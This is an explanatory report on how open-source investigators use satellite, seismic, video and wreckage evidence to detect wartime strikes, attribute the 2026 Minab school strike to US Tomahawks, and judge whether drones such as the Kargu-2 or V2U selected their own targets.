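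An easy way to estimate such errors is to run the test on a date when nothing happened. Ballinger did this for Beirut, where an explosion wrecked the port in August 2020. When he repeated the analysis for the same date in 2019, far fewer places showed a change, and those that did included the port's crane terminal and several building sites.

### Fires seen from orbit

Heat-detecting satellites measure infrared light, usually at two wavelengths. At about 4 micrometres, a surface at 1,000 kelvin (roughly 730 °C) shines about 4,500 times as brightly as ground at 27 °C. At about 11 micrometres, it shines only about 29 times as brightly. A fire that covers a thousandth of a pixel therefore makes the pixel several times brighter at the shorter wavelength but hardly changes it at the longer one. This contrast lets a satellite detect a fire far smaller than a pixel, but not locate it within the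 pixel.

NASA publishes such detections for free, generally within about three hours. The sharper of its two main instruments, VIIRS, has pixels 375 metres across. Each satellite that carries it passes over a given place about twice a day, at around 1:30 a.m. and 1:30 p.m. local time. A bomb's flash lasts a fraction of a second, so the satellite will almost never catch the explosion itself. It detects fires still burning when it passes, but misses those under thick cloud. Weather satellites in fixed positions above the equator, such as Europe's Meteosat, can scan an area every 15 minutes or less, but their pixels are often several kilometres wide, so they detect only large fires.

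Stubble fires, steelworks and gas flares at oil fields produce false leads. Steelworks and flares are easy to filter out because they appear in the same place all year. Stubble fires are harder because they are seasonal and often burn in the same countryside that armies fight over. Analysts can compare the number of fires with the same weeks in earlier years, but war also changes how much land farmers burn.

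These satellites are most useful when something large burns for a long time. The journalist Chris Osieck and colleagues investigated Israeli strikes on oil depots in Tehran by modelling the smoke plumes and the wind with data from Meteosat, the European satellite Sentinel-3 and NASA's Worldview website. CJR reports that they combined this with geolocated videos from social media.

Satellites can also measure the loss of light. NASA's Black Marble project maps artificial light at night and has detected power cuts in Ukraine. But Ranjay Shrestha, who works on the project, told Popular Science that some Ukrainians had switched off their lights to avoid air attack (*Seismic sensors reveal the true intensity of explosions in Ukraine*). Without information from the ground, an analyst could wrongly conclude that a power station had been damaged.

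### Radars that give themselves away

Sentinel-1 can also help locate certain military radars, because they interfere with its images. The satellite transmits at about 5.4 gigahertz and records the faint echoes. Some military radars, including the Patriot system's, operate in the same band. If a ground radar uses nearly the same frequency, its much stronger signal briefly drowns out the echoes and leaves a bright stripe across the image, at right angles to the satellite's path. The radar is somewhere along that stripe. When the satellite passes in the other direction, it records a second stripe at a different angle, and the radar should be near where the two cross. Ballinger built a public tool for finding these stripes, which Bellingcat released in 2022.

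The crossing point is only approximate, especially from east to west, because the satellite's two paths both run roughly north to south and the stripes cross at a shallow angle. The method also works only if the radar stayed in place between the two passes, which may be days apart, and air-defence crews move often to survive. Communications equipment and other radar satellites can leave similar marks, so investigators look for a stripe that recurs in the same place over months and then search ordinary pictures for the vehicles. A missing stripe is weak evidence that no radar was there, since the crew may have switched it off during the pass, and many air-defence radars use other frequencies.

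The same technique can reveal a jammer aimed at radar satellites. Sentinel-1 cannot detect most jammers of satellite navigation, because they transmit at about 1.2 to 1.6 gigahertz, far below the frequencies it receives. Radar satellites that work at lower frequencies, such as the US-Indian NISAR, are better able to detect some of them. Several companies also fly groups of satellites that pick up radio signals and locate a transmitter from small differences in when each satellite receives them. Their main customers include governments, which seldom publish the results.

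### Explosions recorded by a seismic array

An explosion shakes the ground, and the shaking travels much faster than sound through the air. At a distance of 34 kilometres, the first ground wave arrives after about six seconds, a slower one after about ten, and the sound after about 100. The time between the two ground waves gives the distance to the explosion, and the order in which different sensors record the waves gives its direction.

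Dando, Goertz-Allmann and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying attacks in the Russia–Ukraine conflict using seismic array data*, used seismic data to follow the fighting in northern Ukraine almost as it happened. The data came from 24 seismometers near Malyn, about 100 kilometres north-west of Kyiv, which belong to the worldwide network for detecting nuclear tests. The sensors are about two kilometres apart, and their readings are sent to Norway through Vienna. A program in Norway compares the last 0.3 seconds of shaking at each sensor with the last three seconds to find sudden jumps. It then searches every point on a one-kilometre grid for one from which waves would have reached all the sensors at the times recorded.

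The team counted 1,282 explosions between 24 February and 3 November 2022 in an area of about 300 by 222 kilometres. Explosions averaged 29 a day until the end of March, with a peak of 64 on 7 March. There were two on 1 April, as Russian forces were leaving the Kyiv region.

Every day in the first weeks of the invasion, except 25 to 27 February, the array detected more explosions than there were attacks listed on Liveuamap, a website that collects news and social media reports. This is evidence that public reports miss many attacks, but it doesn't show how many, because one reported attack can involve several explosions. On 20 May, the array recorded three explosions within 24 seconds at Malyn's railway station. Almost four hours later, the mayor announced that there had been a missile attack. The program placed the explosions 1.4 kilometres from the crater, and analysts who checked the signals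 by hand placed them within 100 metres of it.

The smallest blasts that Dando and colleagues could confirm had a magnitude of about −0.6, which they estimated as equivalent to between 0.03 and 9 kilograms of TNT. They thought the upper figure more realistic, since a common Russian 152-millimetre shell contains 7.65 kilograms of explosive. The array could therefore probably detect a single artillery shell, but only at fairly short range. It missed small explosions around Chernihiv, 170 kilometres away. Size estimates were also poor for large blasts. The estimate for an air strike on Chernihiv, the largest clearly military explosion in the data, ranged from 352 to 3,083 kilograms, which is too wide to tell one type of bomb or missile from another.

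An explosion that the array detects may come from a mine or quarry rather than an attack. All 53 explosions it recorded in the weeks before the invasion happened in daytime and were linked to mining and quarrying. The program also produced many false detections, because the team had set a low threshold to avoid missing real attacks. On 7 March it found about 95 per cent of the explosions that analysts could confirm, but 58 per cent of its detections were false. On 20 May repeated signals, probably from mines in Belarus, pushed the false share above 90 per cent. The researchers discarded every detection that the program placed in Belarus or among the sensors, then checked the rest by eye. This would also have removed any real explosions in those areas.

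NORSAR, the Norwegian institute where Dando works, now monitors the surroundings of Ukraine's nuclear power plants and alerts Norway's radiation authority to explosions near the reactors. NORSAR's *Objective War Zone Monitoring with Seismic Data* also describes signals from explosions at the Kakhovka dam. Russia and Ukraine blamed each other for the dam's destruction in June 2023. A seismic record can help show whether a dam was blown up or gave way on its own, but it can't identify who planted the explosives.

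### Who could switch the sensors off

Different governments control these sensors, so a state that wanted to hide an attack from every sensor would need help from several other governments.

| Sensor | Detail | New data | Common false detections | Who could cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-1 damage map | 10-metre pixels | Once or twice a week | Building sites, cranes, wet ground | The EU and the European Space Agency |
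| VIIRS heat detection | 375-metre pixels | About twice a day from each satellite | Stubble fires, gas flares, steelworks | The US government |
| Stripes from ground radars | The area where two stripes cross | Days between the two passes | Communications equipment, other satellites | The EU, or the radar's own crew |
| Malyn seismic array | Under 5 km, within 100 km of the array | Continuous | Quarry blasts, distant earthquakes | Ukraine, or an army that captures the site |

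In 2026 the European Union delayed Sentinel-1 data at the US government's request, although only for an area of open sea. Ballinger's tool also depends on Google, whose Earth Engine service stores the images and does the calculations. Motoyama ran most of the analysis on a personal computer to avoid that dependence, but still needed the European images. Radar satellites from companies such as Iceye and Capella Space can show details smaller than a metre, but investigators have to pay for the images, and the companies can refuse to sell them.

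Seismometers are the hardest of these sensors to use in a new war, because they have to be in place nearby before the fighting starts. Northern Ukraine happened to have a dense array, and the Ukrainian government was willing to share the data. In Iran, state institutions run the national seismic networks, and an internet shutdown can keep their readings inside the country.

### What the sensors would record at the grain warehouse

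In the hypothetical attack on the van outside the grain warehouse, the explosion came at 2:40 a.m. A VIIRS satellite would have passed about an hour earlier, and the fire would probably be out by the next pass, around midday. Sentinel-1 might show a change in the warehouse roof some days later if the damage were extensive, but it would not show the loss of the van, which was smaller than a pixel and had not been parked there all year. A seismic array within 100 kilometres could give the best evidence, timing the explosion to within about a second and locating it to within a few kilometres. That would be enough to confirm or reject a resident's video of the fire, and so help answer the first of the five questions, whether, where and when an event happened.

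The sensors would add very little on the second question and almost nothing on the role of AI. Even the pace of the attacks wouldn't show whether AI was involved. The Malyn array recorded 64 explosions on its busiest day, and a single artillery battery can fire that many shells in a few minutes without AI.

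## Identifying the weapon and who fired it

Sensors can detect an explosion, but investigators usually need pictures of the weapon or pieces of it to identify it and who fired it. They had to find this evidence from abroad after a strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran, next to a compound of the Revolutionary Guard's navy. The strike took place on 28 February 2026, the first morning of the war. Iran had cut the internet, and no independent agency could examine the site. Israel denied the attack, and President Trump blamed Iran.

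### Satellite pictures from the first week

On 3 March Al Jazeera (2026) reported that a satellite picture taken at 10:23 a.m. on the day of the strike showed the school undamaged. Iranian officials said the strike happened at 10:45. Amnesty International's *USA/Iran* lists videos posted at 11:49 and at noon that show thick smoke rising from the direction of the compound. The attack must therefore have begun between 10:23 and 11:49, a range that does not depend on either government's account.

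Pictures from 2 and 4 March showed the western half of the school in rubble and damage to at least 12 structures in the compound. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* counted at least seven separate explosions along a line of about 325 metres. Both counts can be right because one explosion, or the fire after it, can damage several buildings. Reuters also searched satellite data for changes and found no other strike within five kilometres up to 2 March. The attacker had evidently chosen this cluster of buildings, so a stray missile was an unlikely explanation.

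On 5 March The New York Times concluded that a precision strike had damaged the school during attacks on the base and that US forces had probably carried it out. CNN published a similar analysis the next day. Ramirez Uribe and Tuquero (2026) reviewed both analyses, among others, for the fact-checking website PolitiFact in *Trump blamed Iran for a strike that hit a girls’ school*.

The evidence was still circumstantial. General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said on 2 March that the navy had fired Tomahawk cruise missiles in southern Iran on the first day. Two days later he showed a map that marked a strike at Minab, but it combined American and Israeli strikes. The Times of Israel's *New clip further implicates US in deadly strike on Iran girls’ school* (2026), an Associated Press (AP) report, gave reasons to suspect the United States rather than Israel. Israel had reported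 no strikes south of Isfahan, 800 kilometres from Minab, while American warships in the Arabian Sea were within range. The US military had also opened a civilian-harm assessment, which under its rules follows an initial finding that it may be responsible.

### Geolocating the Mehr video

On 8 March Mehr, a semi-official Iranian news agency, released a seven-second video of a missile diving onto a building in the compound. If the video was genuine, it was the first public evidence of which weapon the attackers had used. Trevor Ball of Bellingcat geolocated it to a place near the school. AP's journalists then geolocated it themselves, and the BBC's verification team judged it authentic.

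Geolocation starts with a list of fixed features in the picture. For the Mehr video, Bellingcat used trees, buildings, walls, power poles and cables, while AP (2026) mentions a flat-roofed building, power lines and vehicles. The investigator then looks for the same features in satellite images of the place where the video was supposedly filmed. A single feature isn't enough to identify the place, because a town may have hundreds of flat roofs but perhaps only one beside a bent wall and three unevenly spaced poles.

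The investigator then works out where the camera stood. If a pole in the video appears exactly in front of the corner of a building, the camera was somewhere on the straight line through the pole and the corner on the map. Another pair of aligned objects gives another line, and the camera was where the two lines cross. A third pair serves as a check, because the three lines usually won't meet at one point if a match is wrong.

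The investigator draws a line from the camera's position through the explosion. This gives the direction from the camera to the impact but not the distance. To tell which building along the line the missile hit, the investigator needs a video from another angle or a satellite image of the damage.

Someone at a construction site opposite the base filmed the Mehr video. The missile hit a building that was probably the compound's clinic, according to OPB's *Video appears to show U.S. cruise missile striking Iranian school compound* (2026), and smoke was already rising from the part where the school stood. Bellingcat's head of research told PolitiFact that the missile had landed next to the school, which the video directly supported. He added that the same attack had probably struck the school, but this was an inference.

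### Recognising a Tomahawk

Identifying a missile from a few blurred frames depends mostly on its outline. Amnesty's analysts thought this one was very likely a Tomahawk because of its distinctive wings and large, squared fins. Reuters showed the video to five munitions experts, four of whom said it was probably a Tomahawk. The fifth thought it was a glide bomb, an unpowered bomb with wings. Joseph Dempsey of the International Institute for Strategic Studies called it a type of Tomahawk but did not rule out a missile that nobody had seen before.

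The missile's type could point to the attacker because few countries own Tomahawks. The United States was the only party to the war known to have any. Ramirez Uribe and Tuquero report that Japan, the United Kingdom, Australia and the Netherlands also have them, but none was fighting in this war.

### Trump's denial and the claim that Iran has Tomahawks

Trump gave two different explanations. On 7 March, before the Mehr video appeared, he said that Iran had hit the school because its munitions were so inaccurate. The damage didn't fit that explanation. One inaccurate missile might have hit the school by accident, but inaccuracy would not explain separate hits on a row of buildings in one compound and no hits elsewhere within five kilometres. Other people had claimed earlier that the Revolutionary Guard bombed the school, and New Lines Magazine's *The Bombing of an Iranian School* rebutted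 that claim.

On 9 March, after the video came out, Trump suggested that Iran might have Tomahawks and said that many other countries had them. This undercut his first explanation, because the Tomahawk is a precision missile. When PolitiFact asked the White House for evidence that Iran was responsible, a spokesperson cited Trump's later remarks about Tomahawks. No US official produced evidence that Iran had one, although the United States approves every export of the missile and would be well placed to know if one had been lost or diverted.

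To carry out the strike, Iran would have needed Tomahawks, a way to launch them, normally from a ship or submarine, and the ability to program their route. It would also have needed a reason to fire a salvo at its own naval base. The US Navy had published photographs and a video of the destroyer USS Spruance launching a Tomahawk on the day of the strike. Outsiders can't prove that Iran has no hidden Tomahawks, but the attack can be explained without them.

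### Matching the remnants

Also on 9 March, Iranian state media published photographs of missile parts that they said came from the school. An investigator with photographs like these first looks for markings, such as a manufacturer's name, a serial number or a contract number. The investigator then compares the part's shape, screw holes and connectors with those of remnants that others have already identified.

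The New York Times compared the missile parts from Minab with fragments in the Open Source Munitions Portal, a non-governmental database of weapon remnants from conflict zones. The portal's *Fragments of U.S.-Made Missile Seen in Photos Taken by Iran* (2026) explains that the newspaper matched a circuit board and a part made by the company Globe Motors to Tomahawk remnants photographed in Yemen. Serial numbers on the Minab parts also followed the US Defense Department's labelling methods, and the newspaper traced a contract number on one part to a Tomahawk contract. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, examined the photographs for Reuters and found no sign of manipulation or AI generation.

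These checks established that the photographs showed real Tomahawk parts, but not where the parts were found. The photographs show them in Minab only after someone had collected them and laid them on a desk in front of the ruined school, so they could have come from elsewhere in the compound. The Houthis, an Iranian-backed group in Yemen, had also recovered Tomahawk parts in 2025, so Iran could in principle have obtained genuine parts from there. The US Navy could probably settle the matter by comparing the serial numbers with its records of missiles fired.

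Investigators with access to a site can avoid this problem by photographing each fragment before anyone moves it, with the crater and a recognisable building in the frame. In Minab, though, rescuers were understandably digging through the rubble with excavators within hours.

### Timing a video by its shadows

The sun's position can show when someone filmed a video, if the place and date are known. If a 10-metre pole casts a 12-metre shadow on level ground, the sun is about 40 degrees above the horizon, because the tangent of that angle is 10 ÷ 12. In Minab on 28 February the sun reached that height twice, at about 9:25 a.m. and 2:20 p.m. The shadow pointed north-west in the morning, when the sun was in the south-east, and north-east in the afternoon. An investigator who has geolocated the video knows which way is north in the picture, and so can tell from the shadow's direction which of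 the two times is right.

Around midday, the shadow's direction also indicates the time more precisely than its length does. Between 10:30 and 11:30 that morning, the pole's shadow would have shortened only from about 8.6 to 7.2 metres, but it would have rotated by more than 20 degrees. Neither measurement proves the date, because the sun follows almost the same path in mid-October. Reuters dated the Mehr video to 28 February by comparing it with videos of the aftermath and with a satellite picture from that morning showing the buildings still intact.

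In late March, Iran's foreign ministry released two more videos. Bellingcat's *Two Waves of Bombing* geolocates both and uses SunCalc, a website that calculates the sun's position, to time the attack. One video, filmed from about 2.5 kilometres away, shows at least 10 missiles landing within 50 seconds. Its shadows fit a time between 10:30 and 11:30 a.m. The other shows three Tomahawks hitting the clinic and two other buildings. One of these impacts also appears, from a different angle, in the Mehr video, whose shadows fit a time between 1:30 and 2:30 p.m.

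There were therefore at least two waves of strikes. Shadows in a Telegram video of the smouldering school matched the time of the morning wave, so the school was already in ruins when the Tomahawk in the Mehr video hit the clinic. Local media had reported the clinic strike at around 10:45 a.m., about three hours too early.

This weakened one part of the case against the United States. The best pictures of a Tomahawk came from the afternoon, and Bellingcat did not identify the type of missile in the morning video. The fourth explosion in that video is in the area of the school, about 200 metres behind a water tower. But another damaged building stood between the tower and the school, about 100 metres from the school, and the researchers could not tell whether the explosion hit that building or the school. Amnesty also said it could not verify which munition had struck the school.

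The case remained strong because the alternative was so unlikely. Some other force would have had to attack the compound that morning, and the Americans bomb it a few hours later. By the time Bellingcat published its analysis, there was also evidence from inside the US military.

### What the US military found, and what investigators concluded

On 11 March The New York Times reported that a preliminary US military investigation had found the United States responsible for the attack. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) summarises the newspaper's account, which said that officers at US Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The military did not publish the investigation. Lotz's *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* (2026) reports that in May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central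 Command, told a House committee that the attack "correlated" with a US strike. In June Trump said that "mistakes are made" and that nobody had done it on purpose.

Outsiders could check part of the explanation about old data. A satellite picture from October 2013 shows the future school inside the base's guarded perimeter. By October 2016, new walls separated it from the base, it had three entrances of its own, and two guard posts were gone. Later pictures show painted walls and playground markings, and one from December 2025 shows people gathered outside. The school also had a website and a listing in a local business directory. Anyone planning the strike with recent pictures could have seen that the building had changed, but outsiders could not tell from the pictures what data the planners had used.

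Three organisations drew legal conclusions from this evidence.

| Organisation | Main evidence | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Watch, 12 March | The reported US findings, lists of victims | The US violated the laws of war by not taking all feasible precautions |
| Amnesty International, March | More than 30 satellite images, 28 videos, 30 photographs, three interviews | The US was responsible and seriously breached the law by not taking feasible precautions |
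| UN fact-finding mission, 17 September | Interviews, satellite images, videos, munitions analysis, official Iranian statements | Reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and therefore a US war crime |

Human Rights Watch did not at first call the strike a war crime, because that requires someone to have acted deliberately or recklessly. By 27 March, in *Middle East conflict attacks on civilians and harms to children must end* (2026), it was urging the United States to investigate the strike as a war crime. Amnesty also wanted the US investigation to consider any use of AI, and it criticised Iran for putting a school beside a military compound.

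According to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026), the UN mission went further and concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact and had not been hit by a missile that missed the base. The mission counted seven detonation points across the school and the base, with direct hits on the centre of the school. Two missiles hit the school a short time apart, the first on the lower floor and the second on the upper floor, where children had moved. In early March, Middle East Eye's *Iranian girls killed by ‘double-tap’ strikes on Minab school* (2026) had already reported accounts of two strikes from two first responders and a victim's parent.

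The mission did not find that the Americans knew the building they aimed at was a school. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes the mission's conclusion that the failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence" and amounted to recklessness. The physical evidence that the attackers aimed at the building is good, since they used guided weapons and the nearest other building they hit was about 74 metres away. The evidence for recklessness is weaker, because it depends on what checks the planners made or skipped, and Washington did not answer the mission's requests for information and a meeting. The mission inferred the failure largely from how easily anyone could have discovered the school, and from other organisations' findings that old intelligence was the most likely cause.

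A White House spokesperson responded that only Iran had committed war crimes and accused the Human Rights Council of "spouting unserious nonsense for decades", according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. Neither offered a different account of which missile hit the school. Cooper had already linked the attack to an American strike, so by then the dispute was mainly about blame and law.

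### Why the death tolls differ

Published death tolls for the school vary. The Minab prosecutor gave 156, Iranian state media have often given 168, and the Iranian Red Crescent gave the highest figure, 175, early in the war. Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, reports that unnamed independent investigators counted 157 dead, including 123 children. The UN mission counted at least 178 dead in Minab and in a strike on a sports complex in the town of Lamerd. It put the dead in Lamerd at 22, which leaves at least 156 in Minab, consistent with the prosecutor's figure.

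The lower figures are probably closer to the truth, because they come with breakdowns of the victims. Early counts after a building collapses often include missing people who later turn up alive, and can include the same victim twice when an explosion has dismembered bodies, as it had here. A forensic pathologist who examined images for Amnesty concluded that a severed hand and forearm in the rubble very likely belonged to a child.

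Even the detailed death tolls contain errors. On 3 March the Iranian judiciary's news agency reported at least 110 pupils dead, but it listed 66 boys and 54 girls, which adds up to 120. It also listed 26 teachers and four parents, bringing the total to 150. Iran's ambassador in Geneva said 150 students had been killed, perhaps mistaking this total for the number of pupils. The prosecutor gave a total of 156, but Shalev's breakdown of it (120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and a pharmacy technician) adds up to 155.

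Outsiders could confirm the scale of the deaths but not the exact number. Human Rights Watch matched some names on lists of the dead with details on body bags and caskets. Amnesty found that the authorities had published pictures of 119 dead children. Reuters found rows of 20 freshly dug graves in satellite pictures of the town's cemetery on 2 March. Because of the shutdown, Amnesty could not speak directly to witnesses or victims' families.

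### Evidence released by the Iranian state

Most of the close-up evidence, including the Mehr video, the missile parts, the two later videos and nearly all the casualty figures, reached investigators through Iranian state or semi-official media. Iran had an obvious interest in blaming the United States. Amnesty found that Iran had filmed injured children at the ruins for propaganda and forced some families to take part in a state funeral.

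Investigators checked the material against evidence that Iran did not control, such as commercial satellite pictures, the sun's position, Tomahawk remnants from Yemen and statements by American officials. The afternoon video had added captions and pauses, and Bellingcat found two places where frames were out of order. It treated these as minor glitches because the buildings and impacts still matched other footage. Such edits would have been a much more serious problem if the video had been the only evidence.

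Those checks can show that a video is genuine, but not what the government left out. Bellingcat asked the foreign ministry why it had released footage of only part of the morning strike and whether a longer version existed, but got no reply before publication. A longer recording might show which explosion destroyed the school. It might also show something Iran would prefer to hide, such as Guard activity at the base. Reuters could not establish whether the Guard was still using the base at the time of the strike.

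### How long attribution took

Journalists had a plausible attribution five days after the strike, a missile type after eight and matching remnants after nine. News of the US military's preliminary finding followed on the eleventh day. It took until 27 March to work out that there had been two waves, and the UN mission published its conclusions 201 days after the strike. Trump first blamed Iran on the seventh day, before the public evidence included a picture of the weapon.

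The investigators needed recent satellite pictures to show that the school was standing at 10:23 a.m., to map the damage and to confirm which buildings the missiles in the later videos had hit. They were lucky that these pictures dated from 28 February to 4 March, just before Planet began delaying and then withholding its images of Iran. If the strike had happened on 14 March, Planet would not have released its pictures of the damage until 28 March and would have withdrawn them a week later.

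Investigators could still have carried out other steps under the restrictions. Older satellite pictures were enough to geolocate the videos, measure the direction of shadows and show that the school had been separate from the base for about ten years. Identifying the missile required no satellite pictures. Without recent pictures, though, investigators would have found it much harder to refute the claim that a single inaccurate Iranian missile had hit the school.

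## Telling whether a weapon selected its own target

The missile parts from Minab pointed to a Tomahawk, and people choose a Tomahawk's target. A drone with a camera and recognition software is harder to judge, because the same model may attack a truck that its operator marked on a screen or one that its software selected. Investigators who identify such a drone still have to find out whether the operator or the software selected the target.

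### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In March 2020, Libya's UN-backed Government of National Accord, which Turkey had supplied with advanced weapons, launched an offensive near Tripoli against the forces of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021), document S/2021/229, states that combat drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's convoys and retreating soldiers. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes. The report adds that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition". This passage led news outlets to suggest that a robot might have hunted people on its own for the first time.

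The panel's wording was weaker than the headlines suggested. The word "or" does not settle which weapons hit the soldiers, and a drone that can attack without a data link may still have had one. The next paragraph mentions "significant casualties", but grammatically the phrase refers to lost Pantsir air-defence systems, not people.

The annex that the report cites for the Kargu-2 is a one-page infographic about the weapon. It can show what the weapon is and what it can do, but not how anyone used it near Tripoli. The panel may have had better evidence, since it used secure UN archives to store material that could expose its sources.

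Its rules favoured genuine documents and visits to the scene. Where a visit was impossible, it looked for several independent sources and gave more weight to first-hand witnesses and the main participants. It used social media posts only if other sources confirmed them. The pandemic restricted its travel, and its members went to Libya in late November 2020, eight months after the offensive began.

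The panel committed to the "highest achievable" standard of proof, a phrase that sets no fixed threshold. For violations of the law of war, the panel cites both "reasonable grounds to believe" and "beyond a reasonable doubt" in one paragraph of its methodology, although the second is far stricter. The published evidence about the Kargu-2's mode clearly does not meet the stricter standard. The mode also mattered little to the panel's main task of monitoring an arms embargo, because delivering the drone to Libya broke the embargo however its users operated it.

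Ismail Demir, the head of Turkey's defence industries agency, denied that anyone had used the Kargu-2 in this way, but acknowledged that Turkish weapons could have the technology. Turkey had an interest in denying it, but the denial also fits how the drone normally works. Olivier Dujardin of the French research centre CF2R describes the usual procedure in Theatrum Belli's *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye*. The operator watches the drone's video on a tablet and marks a person or vehicle. The drone then follows the target and attacks on command, while the link stays open so the operator can cancel. If jamming cuts the link in the last seconds, the drone can still hit the target the operator marked.

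Dujardin doubts that witnesses could have told this apart from a drone that chose its own target. They would have needed equipment to intercept radio signals and would have had to know which frequencies the Kargu-2 used. He suspects, plausibly but without proof, that the panel extrapolated from the manufacturer's brochure. He also argues that a drone without a data link is of little use, but this argument looks weaker now that Russia has built several such drones.

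Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints an article from The Verge in which two specialists read the passage differently. Jack McDonald of King's College London said that someone could use a Kargu-2 autonomously, "but we don't necessarily know if it was". He also pointed out that the battle involved howitzers and long-range missiles, which makes it hard to link any death to one weapon. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare, thought the panel had "heavily" implied autonomous use. But he accepted that a Kargu-2 in autonomous mode "will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually". If both modes leave the same traces, neither a remnant nor a truthful eyewitness can show which one was used.

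### Processors and receivers in a wreck

A captured drone can provide evidence if enough of it survives. Kallenborn (2025) argues in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* that inspectors should concentrate on weapons already used in combat. Factory inspections work for nuclear weapons because these need rare materials and large plants. Autonomous weapons can be built without either, and hobbyists have made autonomous paintball turrets at home. Russia and Ukraine have each built more than a million drones and lose them in large numbers, so examiners have many wrecks to study.

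Kallenborn points out that the parts a drone lacks can be stronger evidence than the parts it has. The absence of a chip designed for AI is strong evidence that a drone couldn't choose its own target, but the presence of one doesn't show that it did. Similarly, the lack of any means of receiving commands is strong evidence that the drone operated by itself, but a radio receiver doesn't show that an operator was in control, since the operator may not have used it.

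A weapon needs a suitable processor to recognise targets in a video image, but the processor can do other work. It may compare the ground below with stored pictures so that the drone can navigate without satellites, or keep the drone pointed at a vehicle that a person has marked. The table applies this reasoning to a wreck that is complete enough for examiners to be sure a part is missing.

| Parts in the wreck | What could have happened | What the parts rule out |
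|---|---|---|
| AI-capable processor and a receiver | Remote control, tracking of a target a person marked, or selection by software | Very little |
| AI-capable processor, no receiver or cable | Flight to a stored location, tracking of a target marked before launch, or selection by software | A person steering the drone or calling off the attack |
| Receiver, no AI-capable processor | Remote control or flight to a stored location | Software that recognises targets in a camera image |
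| Neither | Flight to a stored location, or homing on a simple signal | Remote control, and recognition of targets in a camera image |

Both of Kallenborn's inferences need qualifying. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1980s, circles for up to nine hours and dives at any air-defence radar whose signal it detects. It does this without AI, so a missing AI chip rules out only weapons that need one to select targets. A drone with no receiver operates by itself, but it may be flying to a target whose coordinates a person entered before launch.

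An explosion can destroy a drone's antenna, so examiners learn little from not finding one in a handful of fragments. A drone that failed to explode may show that its maker never fitted one. Examiners also need to look for a spool of optical fibre, because some drones receive commands through a thin cable that unwinds behind them.

### Russian drones with Nvidia computers

Most published examinations of this kind come from Ukraine, a party to the war. Ukraine wants other governments to tighten sanctions on Russia, and accounts of Russian drones that select their own targets help its case. It also has a reason to get the details right, since its troops have to defend against these drones.

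Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a computer that costs a few hundred dollars and fits in a drone, is the part that attracts most attention. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence agency, the HUR, published the components of a Russian attack drone called the V2U. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) lists a Jetson Orin on a Chinese circuit board, a good camera, a 128-gigabyte drive and a downward-facing laser sensor. The HUR suggested that the drone navigates by comparing its camera's view with pictures on the drive. The agency also stated that the V2U can search for and select targets by itself.

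The V2U drone's parts are better evidence that it can navigate by itself than that it selects its own targets. A drone needs a camera, stored pictures and a laser that measures height to find its way when jamming blocks satellite navigation. According to Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*, target selection depends on whether the developers have trained the drone's AI models well enough, which nobody can tell from a circuit board. Such conditions are easily left out when a claim is repeated. OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), an AI-generated entry in a database of incidents, states without qualification that the V2U has attacked groups of people, including at markets. Investigators could use that entry as a lead, but not as evidence that software chose the victims.

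Other captured drones carried both an AI computer and a radio. The remains of an MS001, a Russian variant of Iran's Shahed drone, contained a Jetson Orin, a thermal camera and a radio modem, according to TechSpot. A Ukrainian official said that the MS001 could identify and prioritize targets. But the modem could have sent data to an operator or to other drones, so the parts don't show whether the drone selected its own targets. United24 Media's *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia’s New AI-Powered Shahed-136 Drone* describes another Shahed, equipped with an Nvidia computer, that operators might have been able to guide from far away through airborne relays. For a further Russian version with a Jetson, the same outlet's *Russia Deploys Upgraded Shahed Drones With Nvidia AI and Western Tech* says only that the computer "is believed to enable" target recognition.

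In August 2026 Ukraine's military intelligence agency, the HUR, found an Nvidia Jetson computer in a Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monochrome. *Nvidia Jetson chip found in Russian cruise missile, Ukraine claims* (Shilov, 2026) reported that this "may indicate" the use of AI, and the chip alone doesn't support a stronger conclusion. For *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles*, Jackson (2026) searched Ukraine's public database of weapon parts in November and found that nine of its 6,377 component records named Nvidia as the manufacturer. Some of those parts came from Zala reconnaissance drones, so finding an Nvidia part in a weapon doesn't show that the weapon selects its own targets.

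Independent examiners have confirmed some of the hardware. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts* identified a Jetson in the Lancet-3, an attack drone, and concluded that it could seek and track specific objects. *Ukranian Drones* reports that Conflict Armament Research, a private organisation that traces weapons, also found AI-enhanced drones among the downed Russian drones it examined. The same article describes similar technology from X-Drone, a Ukrainian company whose software can search for a stationary target such as an oil tank and hit it without a pilot.

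Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist who uses the name "Flash", studied captured V2U drones and found no Russian components. In Ukrainska Pravda's *New AI-powered reconnaissance drone spotted on battlefield* (2025), he said the developer and manufacturer were unknown. He also found that the V2U programme included a reconnaissance model as well as the attack drone. If the two exchanged information, the attack drone's wreck might not contain evidence of the decision that led to the attack.

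### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

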